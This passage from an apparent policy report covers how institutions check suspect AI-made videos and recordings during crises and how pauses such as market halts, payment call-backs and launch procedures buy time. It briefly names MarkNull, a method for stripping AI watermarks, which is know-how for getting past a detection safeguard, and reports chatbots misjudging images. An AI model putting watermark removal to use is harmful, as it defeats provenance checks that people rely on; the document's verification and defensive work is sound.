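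A bank that has to text a correction to its customers in batches could run an experiment by randomizing the order and comparing withdrawals by customers who had received the correction with withdrawals by those still waiting. If 2% of those still waiting withdrew money, against 1% of those already told, about 2,300 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would not require showing anyone the fake or sending anyone's correction later than it might otherwise have gone out.

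Command logs would show when a suspect recording reached a headquarters, what the staff did before checking it, and whether anyone raised an alert. They are the hardest evidence to get because armed forces are unlikely to release them. Armed forces could, however, publish yearly counts of such episodes without revealing the details.

One gap in the evidence on elections is a record of ordinary use. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes an archive that collects AI-made material from the campaigns' own consultants and includes smaller races that get less press coverage. Researchers will learn more from it about how common such material is than about its effects.

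Surveys would help most with protests and votes, if researchers recruited participants beforehand and questioned them within hours of a fake's appearance. After a correction, few people will admit that they believed the fake, and some will misremember. Researchers should ask what people did as well as what they thought, and include people who never saw the fake, because without them they can't estimate how many would have stayed at home anyway.

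## Checking a suspect recording and answering it before the deadline

During an incident, a duty officer has no trading records or same-day surveys to consult, only the suspect item, a telephone and a deadline. She should start with checks that look beyond the file and use software to examine the file last. A faker controls everything in a video but seldom controls the bridge or general it shows, or the traffic cameras.

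If she has colleagues, they can run several checks at once and use the order to decide which result to believe when two disagree. The times below are rough estimates for staff who have practised.

| Check | Typical time | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the supposed speaker or site through a known channel | Minutes | Whether the bridge stands or the order went out | Whether a speaker with a motive to lie is lying |
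| Look for independent witnesses or sensors | Minutes to an hour | Whether a public event happened | Remote or secret events |
| Search for earlier copies | Minutes | That the footage is older than the event | Everything, if the search finds nothing |
| Compare place, weather and light | An hour to a day | That the claimed place or time is wrong | Whether the event happened, if everything matches |
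| Read any provenance record or watermark | Minutes | How someone made the file | Whether the event happened |
| Run detectors | Seconds to minutes | Very little without other evidence | Most of what she needs to know |

### People who would know

On 26 April 2026, just before a Chinese public holiday, a video spread that seemed to show the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie breaking and tourists falling from it. Many people phoned the park to ask about it, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), which carries a police notice on the case. The police later found that a man had made the video with AI to attract followers. A park that expects such calls can put the answer in its recorded greeting, so callers don't have to wait for a member of staff.

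The person checking a suspect recording has to choose the channel for confirming it themselves. Wu and colleagues mention a fraud against Fideuram, an Italian wealth manager, in which criminals combined cloned executives' voices with impersonated message threads. An employee who took such a call and then asked for confirmation in the thread would have been asking the same criminals. Calling a number from the firm's own directory would have avoided this.

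An answer is most informative when the person would have said something different if the recording were genuine. Suppose a leaked recording seems to show a minister taking a bribe, and the public is 69% sure it is real. An innocent minister would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it perhaps 95% of the time. A denial therefore multiplies the odds that the recording is real by 0.95, which lowers the public's belief from 69% to 68%. But a candidate who had really withdrawn from an election would have no reason to deny it, so if a recording seems to show her withdrawing, her denial shows that it is fake.

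A minister with a motive to lie can still help by giving details that others can check, such as where he was that afternoon and who was with him. When a recording concerns a building, sending someone to look at it gives better evidence than any statement about it, because the person making the statement may have a motive to lie.

### Witnesses, earlier copies and shadows

A real public event leaves evidence beyond what people post online. In July 2026 a video seemed to show a bus hanging off the Nansha Bridge in southern China and a small truck falling on top of it. 千龙网's *公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频（2026·07·20）* (2026) reports that traffic on the bridge was normal and that no such accident had happened, which was enough to refute the video. The article adds that the bridge's name was distorted in the video and that a mark in the corner showed the name of the AI tool, Doubao, but a more careful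 faker could have avoided both mistakes.

Searching for earlier copies takes a few minutes and often ends the inquiry, since footage posted before an event can't show it. The checker takes several still frames from the video and runs each through an image search, preferably on more than one platform. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, used the image search in the Chinese video app Douyin to trace a clip that had gone viral as real footage back to a post of 23 February 2026. The user had labelled it as AI-generated, as Douyin requires, and all of that user's other clips seemed to be AI-made too.

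An image search can also identify genuine pictures of the wrong thing. When the Hongqi Bridge in south-west China partly collapsed on 11 November 2025, Lead Stories found people illustrating the news with photographs of other bridges. A checker therefore has to verify the event and the picture separately.

If the search finds nothing, the result means very little, because a new fake has no earlier copies. Time zones can also make a clip seem to predate the event it shows. When it is 7 a.m. on Tuesday in London, it is 11 p.m. on Monday in California, so a California timestamp can date a clip of a Tuesday morning explosion in London to Monday.

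The next check is whether the footage matches the claimed location. On 17 July 2026 a mountainside collapsed in Pengshui, in Chongqing, and buried a main road. One man posted footage of it and said it showed Xipeng, another part of Chongqing. A second man attributed the rescue scenes to an earthquake. Shop signs, the line of the hills or the shape of a bridge could show that the first claim was false, but not the second, because only the cause was wrong and the place and date were right.

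Light can test the claimed time. If the sun stands at an angle e above the horizon, an upright object casts a shadow of length

shadow = height ÷ tan(e)

A 10-metre lamp post casts a shadow of 17.3 metres when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and 5.8 metres when it is at 60. Anyone can look up the sun's angle for a given place, date and hour. If a video captioned as midday shows the post's shadow at nearly twice its height, but the sun was at 60 degrees at noon on the claimed date and in the claimed place, the caption has the wrong time, date or place. Weather records can be used to check a caption in a similar way.

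A mismatch is strong evidence that a caption is false, but a match is weaker evidence than it used to be that the caption is true. Wu and colleagues note that some image generators now search the web while they work, so a fabricated scene can include accurate landmarks and weather. A faker can also start from a real photograph. On 2 February 2026 a bridge under construction in Jiangsu, eastern China, collapsed and killed five people. The next day a Douyin user posted a clip that he said showed the collapse. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) concludes that an AI tool probably made the clip from a photograph taken during construction, so the place would have looked right. A television station in Inner Mongolia used part of the clip in a news segment before deleting its post.

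### What a provenance record proves

The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. A camera or editing program records statements about the file, such as the device, the time and any edits, and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key and attaches the result to the file. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature against a certificate from a body they trust.

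If both checks succeed, the recipient knows that the holder of the key made those statements about that exact file. The picture can still mislead, because someone can use a signing camera to film an actor or a screen playing a fake.

The Chongqing bridge-collapse hoax mentioned earlier had an accurate AI label, but its publisher still spent six days in detention because the emergency was invented. A viewer who read and understood the label would have known the collapse wasn't real, but a label in the corner can be easy to miss beside a picture of a falling bridge. It may also be lost the first time someone reposts the picture, as with Annie Lab's clip. Not every viewer takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" either, since news programmes use AI reconstructions of real accidents.

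A missing provenance record is not strong evidence of anything. Most genuine footage from a disaster has none, because most phones and apps don't add one, and uploading often removes it. An institution that treated unsigned footage as suspect would reject most of what real witnesses sent.

An invisible watermark lasts better than attached data because the generator hides it in the picture itself. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* describes a clip of water destroying houses, shared thousands of times as footage of a real flood that killed over 1,000 people. Google's watermark, SynthID, showed that the company's AI had generated the clip. The clip also had visible faults, with motorbikes vanishing and people walking towards the wave.

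A watermark is close to decisive evidence of how someone made a file, though a genuine photograph with one small AI edit may also carry one. The lack of a watermark is not evidence that a file is genuine, since many generators don't add one. Wu and colleagues also cite MarkNull, a method presented at a security conference in August 2026 that strips watermarks from AI images. Fakers have more reason to use MarkNull as more people rely on watermarks.

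### How well people and software spot fakes

In all the recent tests, looking hard at a video was a poor way to tell whether it was real. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips and asked them to tell which were which. Participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 64% of the real clips but only 43% of those AI had made from a written description, which is worse than guessing. They often mistook real clips of natural environments for AI, so viewers may also reject real footage of floods and landslides.

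Official statements are hardly easier to check. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips of a single person speaking in public, including official statements and studio interviews. The fakes came from seven recent generators. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. The best deepfake detectors did little better than chance.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a crisis in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*. They took 1,830 clips of real events in ten categories of social risk, including wars, disasters and public emergencies, and used nine video generators to create fake footage from the first frame of each clip. Someone seems to have made the Jiangsu clip in roughly this way. Reviewers spotted 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those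 from commercial ones. They spotted 40.7% of the fakes from Seedance 2.0, one of the commercial generators.

Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The seven scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public test sets. On the crisis clips, they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator.

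In one test, AI models specially trained to catch generated video caught 46.0% of the fakes at first, but only 1.4% after a simulation of what happens to a video as people share it on social media. Suspect items have usually been shared this way before they reach an institution, so a detector's verdict of "real" on a forwarded clip is almost no evidence that the clip is authentic. A checker should look for the earliest and least compressed copy before running any detector.

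#### Why a good detector is usually wrong when it raises the alarm

Suppose a much better detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 10% of real items. An emergency control room runs it on everything the public sends in, and 5% of those items are fake. Out of 1,000 items, the detector flags 45 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 real ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

The detector is working normally. Real items are so much more common than fakes that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the fakes it catches. The table shows how the answer changes with the share of fakes. It also includes results for people, who caught 52.6% of fakes and wrongly rejected 24% of real clips in a test by Shykula and colleagues.

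| Share of items that are fake | Alarms that are right: 90%/10% detector | "Fake" verdicts that are right: human viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% |

So a detector is more useful after the other checks than before them. If a phone call goes unanswered, no second clip exists and the account is a week old, the item may already be as likely fake as not, and an alarm then raises the probability that it is fake to 90%. The same alarm on an unfiltered feed should only move an item up the queue. The imaginary detector is quite good for that purpose, because only five of the 860 items it clears are fake.

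A second detector helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots, as it probably does. Fact-checkers ran two tools on a video of a bridge falling after an earthquake, and both flagged it as AI-made, though Fact Crescendo's *False* adds that such tools are not definitive proof on their own. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of real recordings. If they made their mistakes independently, a recording flagged by both would be fake 81% of the time on the feed where 5% of recordings are fake. But Liang and colleagues picked out 633 fakes that all five of their reviewers had taken for real, and the seven conventional detectors averaged slightly worse than chance on them, so the fakes most likely to fool the duty officer are likely to fool her software as well.

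### Chatbots and outside experts

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a video is real. During the war with Iran, Grok placed a real photograph of a bombed school in the wrong country, and before the American midterms two other chatbots repeated a Russian fabrication. Earlier, in 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, Grok had alternately confirmed and denied the damage shown in an AI-made video of a destroyed airport, sometimes within the same minute. That year the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked seven chatbots for the place, date and source of news photographs, and none was consistently right.

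The models have improved greatly since then, but they still struggle to judge a video by its appearance. Liang and colleagues tested ten general AI models on the crisis clips. Even the larger models' results varied with the wording of the question and the generator used to make the clip. On the fakes that had fooled every reviewer, Google's Gemini scored about 55%, where guessing scores 50%.

A chatbot may misjudge the pixels, as in that test, or it may search the web and find the same false captions the user has already seen, which seems to have happened with the Russian video. Sometimes it can use a real detection tool. Google's Gemini app, for example, can look for a SynthID watermark, and finding one is good evidence. The user should therefore ask the chatbot what it checked and open the pages it cites. Chatbots are also quite good at suggesting where to look.

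When local checks fail, specialists can examine the file. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that passes disputed recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic laboratories. *Prepare, Don't Panic* sets out the organisation's work and makes twelve recommendations, including fairer access to detection around the world.

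Expert analysis can be slow. In April 2023 two audio clips surfaced in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the clips were machine-generated. He lost the finance ministry in May. The news site Rest of World had analysts examine the clips and published the results in July, more than two months after they surfaced. The analysts agreed that the second clip was authentic but couldn't determine whether the first was.

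The delay includes the journalists' own work, so it isn't a fair measure of the laboratories' speed. Experts can be much faster. Hany Farid's opinion on the fake of a Pakistani spokesman and the London police's finding on the false recording of Sadiq Khan both came within about two days. That is fast enough for a court or an election a week away, but not for a command post. An institution that expects to need an outside laboratory should agree with it in advance who sends the file, in what format, and how soon the laboratory will reply. It should ask for the laboratory's median turnaround time and the time within which nine out of ten cases come back.

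### The first public answer

In the earlier example of a water company, the duty manager heard of the fake video at 10:05, and a head teacher closed her school at 11:00, before the company had said anything. It could have spoken at 10:15 without knowing whether the water was safe. It might have said:

*We have seen a video about contaminated water. We did not publish it. We are testing the supply now and will report here at 11:00. If you are worried, use bottled water until then.*

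Every sentence in the statement is true whatever the test result. The company knows whether it published the video, even if it doesn't yet know whether the water is safe. The statement also gives a time for the next update, which makes it easier for a head teacher to wait. The advice causes little inconvenience if the water is fine and protects people if it isn't. If the company had said "the video is fake, the water is safe" at 10:15, it would have been guessing about the water.

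A refutation should state which claim is false. The bridge collapse in Jiangsu and the wave on the Nepal–Tibet border were both real events, although the clips of them were fake. An official who announces only that "the bridge collapse video is AI-generated" will leave some people thinking that no bridge fell. The *Debunking Handbook*, a 2020 guide by a group of psychologists, recommends opening with the true fact, warning once that a falsehood is coming, explaining how it misleads, and repeating the fact at the end. An official following this advice in Jiangsu would first confirm the collapse and the deaths.

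An explanation helps because a false story often still influences people after a bare denial, and it can do so even when the denial is quick and people believe it. In experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky reported in 2026, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The video still influenced how they judged the person, even when they had been told that this particular video was fake.

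#### Who speaks, and where

The best person to answer a suspect recording is someone with direct knowledge and no obvious motive to mislead. An engineer at a water treatment works can speak about the water better than the company's chairman, and an election office can say who is on the ballot better than a candidate's campaign. Where the public distrusts the institution, the institution should invite someone the public does trust to inspect the facts firsthand and report on them.

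The speaker needs permission to act. If a denial requires a signature from someone on an aeroplane, V grows by the length of the flight. Staff can approve wording ahead of time for the predictable cases (a false closure, a false evacuation, a false resignation) and name two people, either of whom may release it alone.

Readers also have to be able to tell that the denial is real, since a faker can forge one. A video of the accused leader calling the first video fake is weak evidence because it could be forged too. A statement on the institution's own website, at an address it has already publicised, is better, and the institution's social media posts should link to it. For a leader, a live appearance before reporters who can ask unplanned questions is better still, as it would have been in Gabon. An institution also needs a second channel with a different password in case the first is hacked.

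#### When to say nothing

A denial tells people about the fake. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, and a false recording about it has reached R of them. Left alone, 5% of those who hear it will withdraw. A public denial halves that, which prevents withdrawals by 2.5% of R. But the denial also reaches everyone who had heard nothing, and 0.5% of them take fright and withdraw. It does more good than harm when

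0.025 × R > 0.005 × (100,000 − R)

which means once R passes about 16,700, or one customer in six. If the recording has reached only 2,000 people, the denial prevents 50 withdrawals and causes 490.

The percentages are invented, and no bank will know its real ones. But the calculation shows why a bank should count how many people have seen an item before it answers, and why it should first reply only where the item is circulating. Call-centre staff and branch managers need the facts from the start, since worried customers will ask them. Because R can rise from 2,000 to 50,000 in an hour, the bank should have a public statement ready and decide in advance what value of R will trigger its release.

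Silence is the wrong choice if even one decision-maker may act irreversibly on the recording. A local commander or head teacher, for example, needs to know at once, and a direct call can warn them without telling the public. Silence is also wrong once reporters start asking about the recording.

### Warnings before the fake appears

One form of prebunking warns people about a technique, such as emotive language or a false choice between two options. In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos of this kind as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique. The gain was small, and recognising a rhetorical trick doesn't help much in deciding whether a picture of a burning refinery is genuine.

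The other form predicts a specific falsehood. Ukraine's officials did this two weeks before the fake video of Zelensky surrendering appeared. The American government had tried something similar on 3 February 2022, announcing that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. An Associated Press reporter pressed the State Department spokesman for evidence, but the spokesman offered only the announcement itself. Russia invaded three weeks later, but no such film became the pretext. The warning may have spoiled the plan, or Russia may have dropped it for other reasons or never settled on it. A government that makes predictions it can't support will be less credible when it needs to deny something.

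A specific warning is easier to give when it doesn't depend on intelligence about a planned fake. In every campaign, an election office can tell voters that it will post any candidate's withdrawal on its own website and that they should ignore any other announcement. The office doesn't have to guess which candidate will be targeted, and voters know where to check before a fake appears.

Taiwan's government sets its ministries a time limit, usually given as one or two hours, for answering a false story about their work. Answers are limited to about 200 characters and two pictures so that people can forward them in the same chat groups as the rumour. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, called this approach "humour over rumour". In February 2020 people began hoarding toilet paper after a rumour that mask factories were using up the raw material. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, published a cartoon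 of himself wiggling his bottom, with a reminder that everyone has only one and a table showing that masks and toilet paper use different materials. The panic passed soon afterwards. Tang credits the cartoon, though shops refilling their shelves would have ended it too.

Under Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, in place since the 2019 federal election, a panel of five of the country's most senior civil servants can announce during the campaign that an incident threatens a free and fair election. Ministers are meant to avoid major decisions during that period. The panel must agree unanimously or by consensus, and it judges the effect on the whole election. It made no such announcement in 2019, 2021 or 2025.

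| | Taiwan's ministries | Canada's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The ministry that knows the facts | Five senior civil servants |
| Threshold | Low: a false story about the ministry's work | Very high: a threat to the election itself |
| Speed | One or two hours | No fixed limit |
| Main risk | Hasty answers, and publicity for obscure rumours | Saying nothing until it is too late |

Fast and slow responses suit different problems. A ministry can answer a claim about toilet paper within an hour because it already knows the facts, and a mistake would be embarrassing but easy to fix. If the state wrongly tells voters that a recording of a candidate is a foreign fake, it has interfered in the election itself, so it needs to accept some delay to be believed. But if a fake is released on the evening before the vote, five people who must agree on its effect probably won't do so before the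 polls open.

Canada partly got around this problem in 2025. During the campaign, a task force of security agencies held regular press briefings and reported a Chinese-linked operation on WeChat concerning Mark Carney, the prime minister, without the panel having to declare that the election was in danger. Other countries could copy this intermediate step, in which officials describe what they see and let voters judge how much it matters. Taiwan's clock has a different flaw, because it starts when the ministry notices the rumour. Nobody seems to have measured how either system affects what people believe.

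### Calling a genuine recording fake

Pressure to answer fast also produces false denials. If an institution announced that a clip was fake whenever its staff thought so by eye, 5% of clips were fake, and staff were as accurate as the viewers in the base-rate table, nine in ten of those announcements would be wrong. Saying "We have not been able to confirm this" satisfies people more slowly but doesn't discredit a witness who was telling the truth.

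In March 2021 Myanmar's military, which had seized power the month before, broadcast a video of the detained former chief minister of Yangon saying that he had given money and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the ousted leader. His voice and lips seemed wrong, and people ran the video through an online detector, which labeled it a deepfake with high confidence. Specialists thought it was more probably a poor-quality recording of a real man, possibly speaking under duress. Even if the recording was real, there was good reason to distrust the video because his statement may have been false. WITNESS, whose staff wrote about Myanmar at the time, argues that such claims of "deepfake" undermine true footage from places like Myanmar.

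Private individuals also dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) lists a man in Yangzhou who claimed that a company's own video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Police say it was genuine. His was one of 14 cases, most of which ended in administrative penalties. After the Pengshui landslide, police also punished two people who had repeated hearsay that an exploding fireworks store had caused it. Such punishments may discourage witnesses who aren't quite sure what they saw from speaking up, and independent witnesses are among the best evidence a checker has.

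Politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation, at least in surveys, an effect called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false claim raised support among both opponents and supporters, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent.

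Calling a scandal fake helped politicians when participants read about it, but did little good when they saw it on video. Video was harder to dismiss because people trusted it, and that trust is probably lower after the war with Iran and the 2026 midterms. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. They also measured support for a politician, not whether a villager would leave home after a warning.

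Warnings can also lower trust. In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about political deepfakes before showing them videos. The warning made people more inclined to think that real videos were fake, and didn't help them identify manipulated ones. This is a reason to prefer a warning like the election office's, which tells people where to find the truth, over a general announcement that nothing they see can be trusted.

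Someone who holds a genuine recording can make a false denial harder to sustain, preferably before publication, by keeping the original file unaltered, noting who recorded it and when, and looking for a second recording from another device. The second recording is most useful if it comes from a stranger, because a forger can fake another angle too. If the subject then claims that AI made the recording, the holder can give the original to two laboratories that the subject would find hard to call biased, and ask which words the subject disputes. If the subject says the conversation never happened, the holder can check that claim against phone records and the accounts of other people who were in the room.

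## Pausing the decision

When staff can't finish checking an item before the deadline, they can sometimes move the deadline. Many institutions already have rules for this, though most wrote them for panics, fraud, faulty radar or riots. A workable rule specifies what triggers the pause, which person or program decides, how long the pause lasts and how it ends.

| Pause | Trigger | Who decides | Length | How it ends |
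|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Nobody: it is automatic | 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, the rest of the day at 20% | Exchanges reopen each share with an auction |
| US single-share limit | A price sits for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average | Nobody: it is automatic | 5 minutes, sometimes longer | Auction |
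| News halt in one share | A company has major news coming, or the exchange wants an explanation | Exchange staff | Usually until the news has spread | The exchange announces a reopening time |
| Suspended withdrawals | A bank is running out of cash | The bank, a regulator or the government | Days to weeks | The bank reopens, usually with outside money, or fails |
| Held payment (UK) | A bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | The bank | Up to 72 hours longer than usual | The bank pays or refuses |
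| Call-back | New payment details or an unusual order | Whoever receives the request | Minutes to hours | A known contact confirms or denies it |
| Military hotline | An incident that the other side might misread | Either government | No limit | No formal end |
| US–China AI channel | A "serious incident", which neither side has defined in public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Extended or postponed vote | Violence, disaster or a closed polling place | A court, official or legislature, depending on the country | Minutes to months | A new closing time or date |

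### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause helps if the item is fake and the check finishes in time, and does harm if the item is real. Let p be the chance that the item is fake, L the loss from acting on a fake, C the cost of delay if the item is real, and q the chance that checking finishes within the pause. On average, pausing saves p × q × L and costs (1 − p) × C. It is worth doing when

p > C / (qL + C)

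If L = 100 and C = 20, in any unit, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%, when the check is certain to finish. It rises to 20/70, or about 29%, when the check has only an even chance of finishing.

A duty officer who puts the chance of a fake at 20% should pause only if q, her chance of getting an answer, is above 80%. A direct phone number for the right engineer might raise q from 50% to 90% and would cost almost nothing.

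A longer pause raises q but also raises C. In this invented example, L is still 100:

| Length of pause | q | C | Threshold for p | Average gain if p = 20% | If p = 50% | If p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.3 | 5 | 14% | 2 | 12.5 | 23 |
| 1 hour | 0.7 | 20 | 22% | −2 | 25 | 52 |
| 4 hours | 0.9 | 60 | 40% | −30 | 15 | 60 |

Slight suspicion justifies a 15-minute pause, and strong suspicion justifies a four-hour one. An institution that is unsure how strong its suspicion is could start with 15 minutes and extend the pause only if the first checks make the item look more suspicious.

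The formula assumes that a pause does no harm when the item is fake, which is rarely quite true. A bank that holds up transfers for an hour annoys its customers whether the item is real or fake. If the harm from pausing over a fake is F, the threshold becomes C / (qL + C − F), and with F = 10 and q = 0.5 it rises from 29% to 33%. The formula also assumes that people act on the item if the pause ends without an answer. A plan should state what happens in that case, because otherwise staff will argue about it when they have the least time.

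Under the formula, people should not wait when C is very large, as it is after a real missile warning. They should take shelter first and ask questions once they are there.

### Market halts and the four false reports

A US market-wide halt depends on how far prices fall, which is very weak evidence of whether the news behind the fall is true. None of the four false reports described earlier would have triggered a halt.

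After the tweet from AP's hacked account in 2013, the S&P 500 fell 0.93%. It would have had to fall more than seven times as far to trigger a market-wide trading halt. The dip after the Pentagon image would have had to be 27 times as large. The false tariff headline of April 2025 pushed prices up, and market-wide halts don't apply to rises. Butler, in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers Explained*, dates the last such halt to the crash of 2020. The Hormuz post moved oil prices, which the S&P 500 halt rule doesn't cover. A similar rule for oil would probably have halted trading before the energy secretary's post, since the price had already fallen by more than a tenth that day on other war news.

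Lowering the trigger wouldn't solve this. The index falls 1% below its previous close on dozens of days in a typical year, nearly always because of true news or no news. In 2013, a 0.9% trigger would have stopped trading almost exactly at the bottom and kept people from buying back for 15 minutes, even though the AP took only four minutes to announce the hack.

A fifteen-minute halt would have been slightly too short in the other two share-price cases. A halt at 10:09, when shares reached their lowest point after the Pentagon image, would have ended at 10:24, three minutes before the fire service's denial. A halt at 10:15, during the tariff rally, would have ended at 10:30, three minutes before a CNBC reporter relayed the White House denial.

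Single-share limits respond to rapid price moves, whether up or down. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. A fake that moves every share by 1% stays well within that band, but a fake about a single company might push its share price near the limit.

News halts work best against fakes about a company, because exchange staff can ask the company whether the story is true. On 25 August 2000 a forged press release claimed that Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, was restating its earnings and had lost its chief executive. Its shares fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes. Nasdaq stopped trading in them, Emulex denied the story, and the shares recovered most of the loss that afternoon. People who sold during those 16 minutes still lost money, and the forger made about $240,000 before the FBI caught him. A halt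 would not have helped with false reports of an explosion at the White House or a change in tariffs, because there was no company to ask.

### Do market halts calm people?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, weighed the evidence when it made the current trading-halt rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022). The market had halted four times under those rules, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The news behind the price falls was real, so the halts are evidence on whether a pause calms frightened traders, but not on whether it gives them time to identify false news.

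A working group of exchanges and trading firms found that prices were steadier after the halts, and the New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or soon after the opening (one second after it on 16 March), so there was little or no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also usually fluctuate most at the opening and then settle, even without a halt. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm and that trading had stopped and restarted properly.

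Better evidence may take decades to collect. The working group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the index had fallen by 7% or more.

### Banks and payments

In June 2014, just after Bulgarian regulators took over one large bank, anonymous emails and text messages falsely claimed that others were in trouble. On Friday 27 June, customers withdrew about 800 million levs (some €400 million) from First Investment Bank within hours, and the bank closed its branches until Monday. Over the weekend, the government arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion levs for Bulgarian banks, with the European Commission's approval. By Monday the bank could pay anyone who asked, and the run faded.

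The pause lasted one weekend, and cash was available when it ended. The US national bank holiday of March 1933 also worked partly because banks had access to cash when they reopened. President Roosevelt closed every bank for a week, and officials let the sound ones reopen first, with the Federal Reserve ready to supply them with currency. The economist William Silber found that Americans had put back more than half of the cash they had hoarded within two weeks. Without that backing, customers would have learned from the closure only that they couldn't get their money.

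Deposit insurance removes the motive to run only up to a limit, currently $250,000 per depositor at each American bank and £120,000 in Britain. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the American limit. Regulators closed the bank on a Friday and promised on Sunday that every depositor would get all their money, so a weekend again gave officials time.

Payments are easier to pause because one employee can do it by calling back on a number from the firm's own records. A two-person rule adds a colleague who must approve the payment separately. If a cloned voice fools 40% of employees, it would fool two people who judge independently only 16% of the time. If both listen to the same call in the same room, the figure is probably close to 40%, because whatever convinced the first is likely to convince the second. Other colleagues on the call may also be fake, as were all those the Arup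 employee saw on screen. The second person should therefore make the call-back and not join the call.

Money that has already been sent may still be recoverable. The FBI reported that in 2023 its recovery team froze $538 million of the $758 million lost in about 3,000 cases, or 71%. Victims had reported these cases quickly enough to be worth pursuing, so the average victim does worse. In terms of the two clocks, a transfer becomes hard to undo when the criminals move the money on, and a fast call to the bank can still stop it before then.

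### Orders and launch decisions

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had prepared it with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that American forces had made plans to intercept the ship. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

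*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relies on four anonymous sources and reports that nobody faked anything on purpose. Even so, no other AI-made falsehood is publicly known to have come as close to causing a clash between two nuclear powers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, traces the flawed report to an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model. The time needed to plan a boarding served as the pause, and a missile strike on the ship would have needed much less time.

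One remedy is to require a second source with a different origin before any use of force that can wait. A ship at sea will usually still be there in an hour, so C is small. If acting on a report could start a war, L is enormous, so pausing is better under the formula even when p is very low.

Nuclear launch is the hardest case. In the United States the president alone can order one, and the military checks codes to confirm that the order comes from the president. At the missile silos, two officers must act together. A deepfake of the president therefore can't order a launch, but none of these safeguards protects against a real president who has been deceived.

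Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. After detection and briefing, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads land. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario onto a live computer. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and found in about six minutes that there were no missiles. A 15-minute check could have come too late to inform the president's decision.

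Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information during a crisis. That would lower q, because officers would have more to check in the same few minutes.

Proposals to allow more time for the decision include giving up the option of launching before incoming warheads land, and storing missiles so that crews need hours to prepare them. Delay is less risky than it seems for a country with submarines at sea, because they would survive to retaliate even if the country lost its silos. The American government has rejected storing missiles this way, arguing in its 2010 nuclear review that two countries racing to make missiles ready again might each be tempted to fire first. That is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the first proposal, which changes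 only when a president would use the missiles.

### Hotlines and the new AI channel

A hotline raises q, because the government accused of an attack can answer within minutes. It doesn't pause the decision by itself, but it would if each side also had a rule to try the line before doing anything irreversible.

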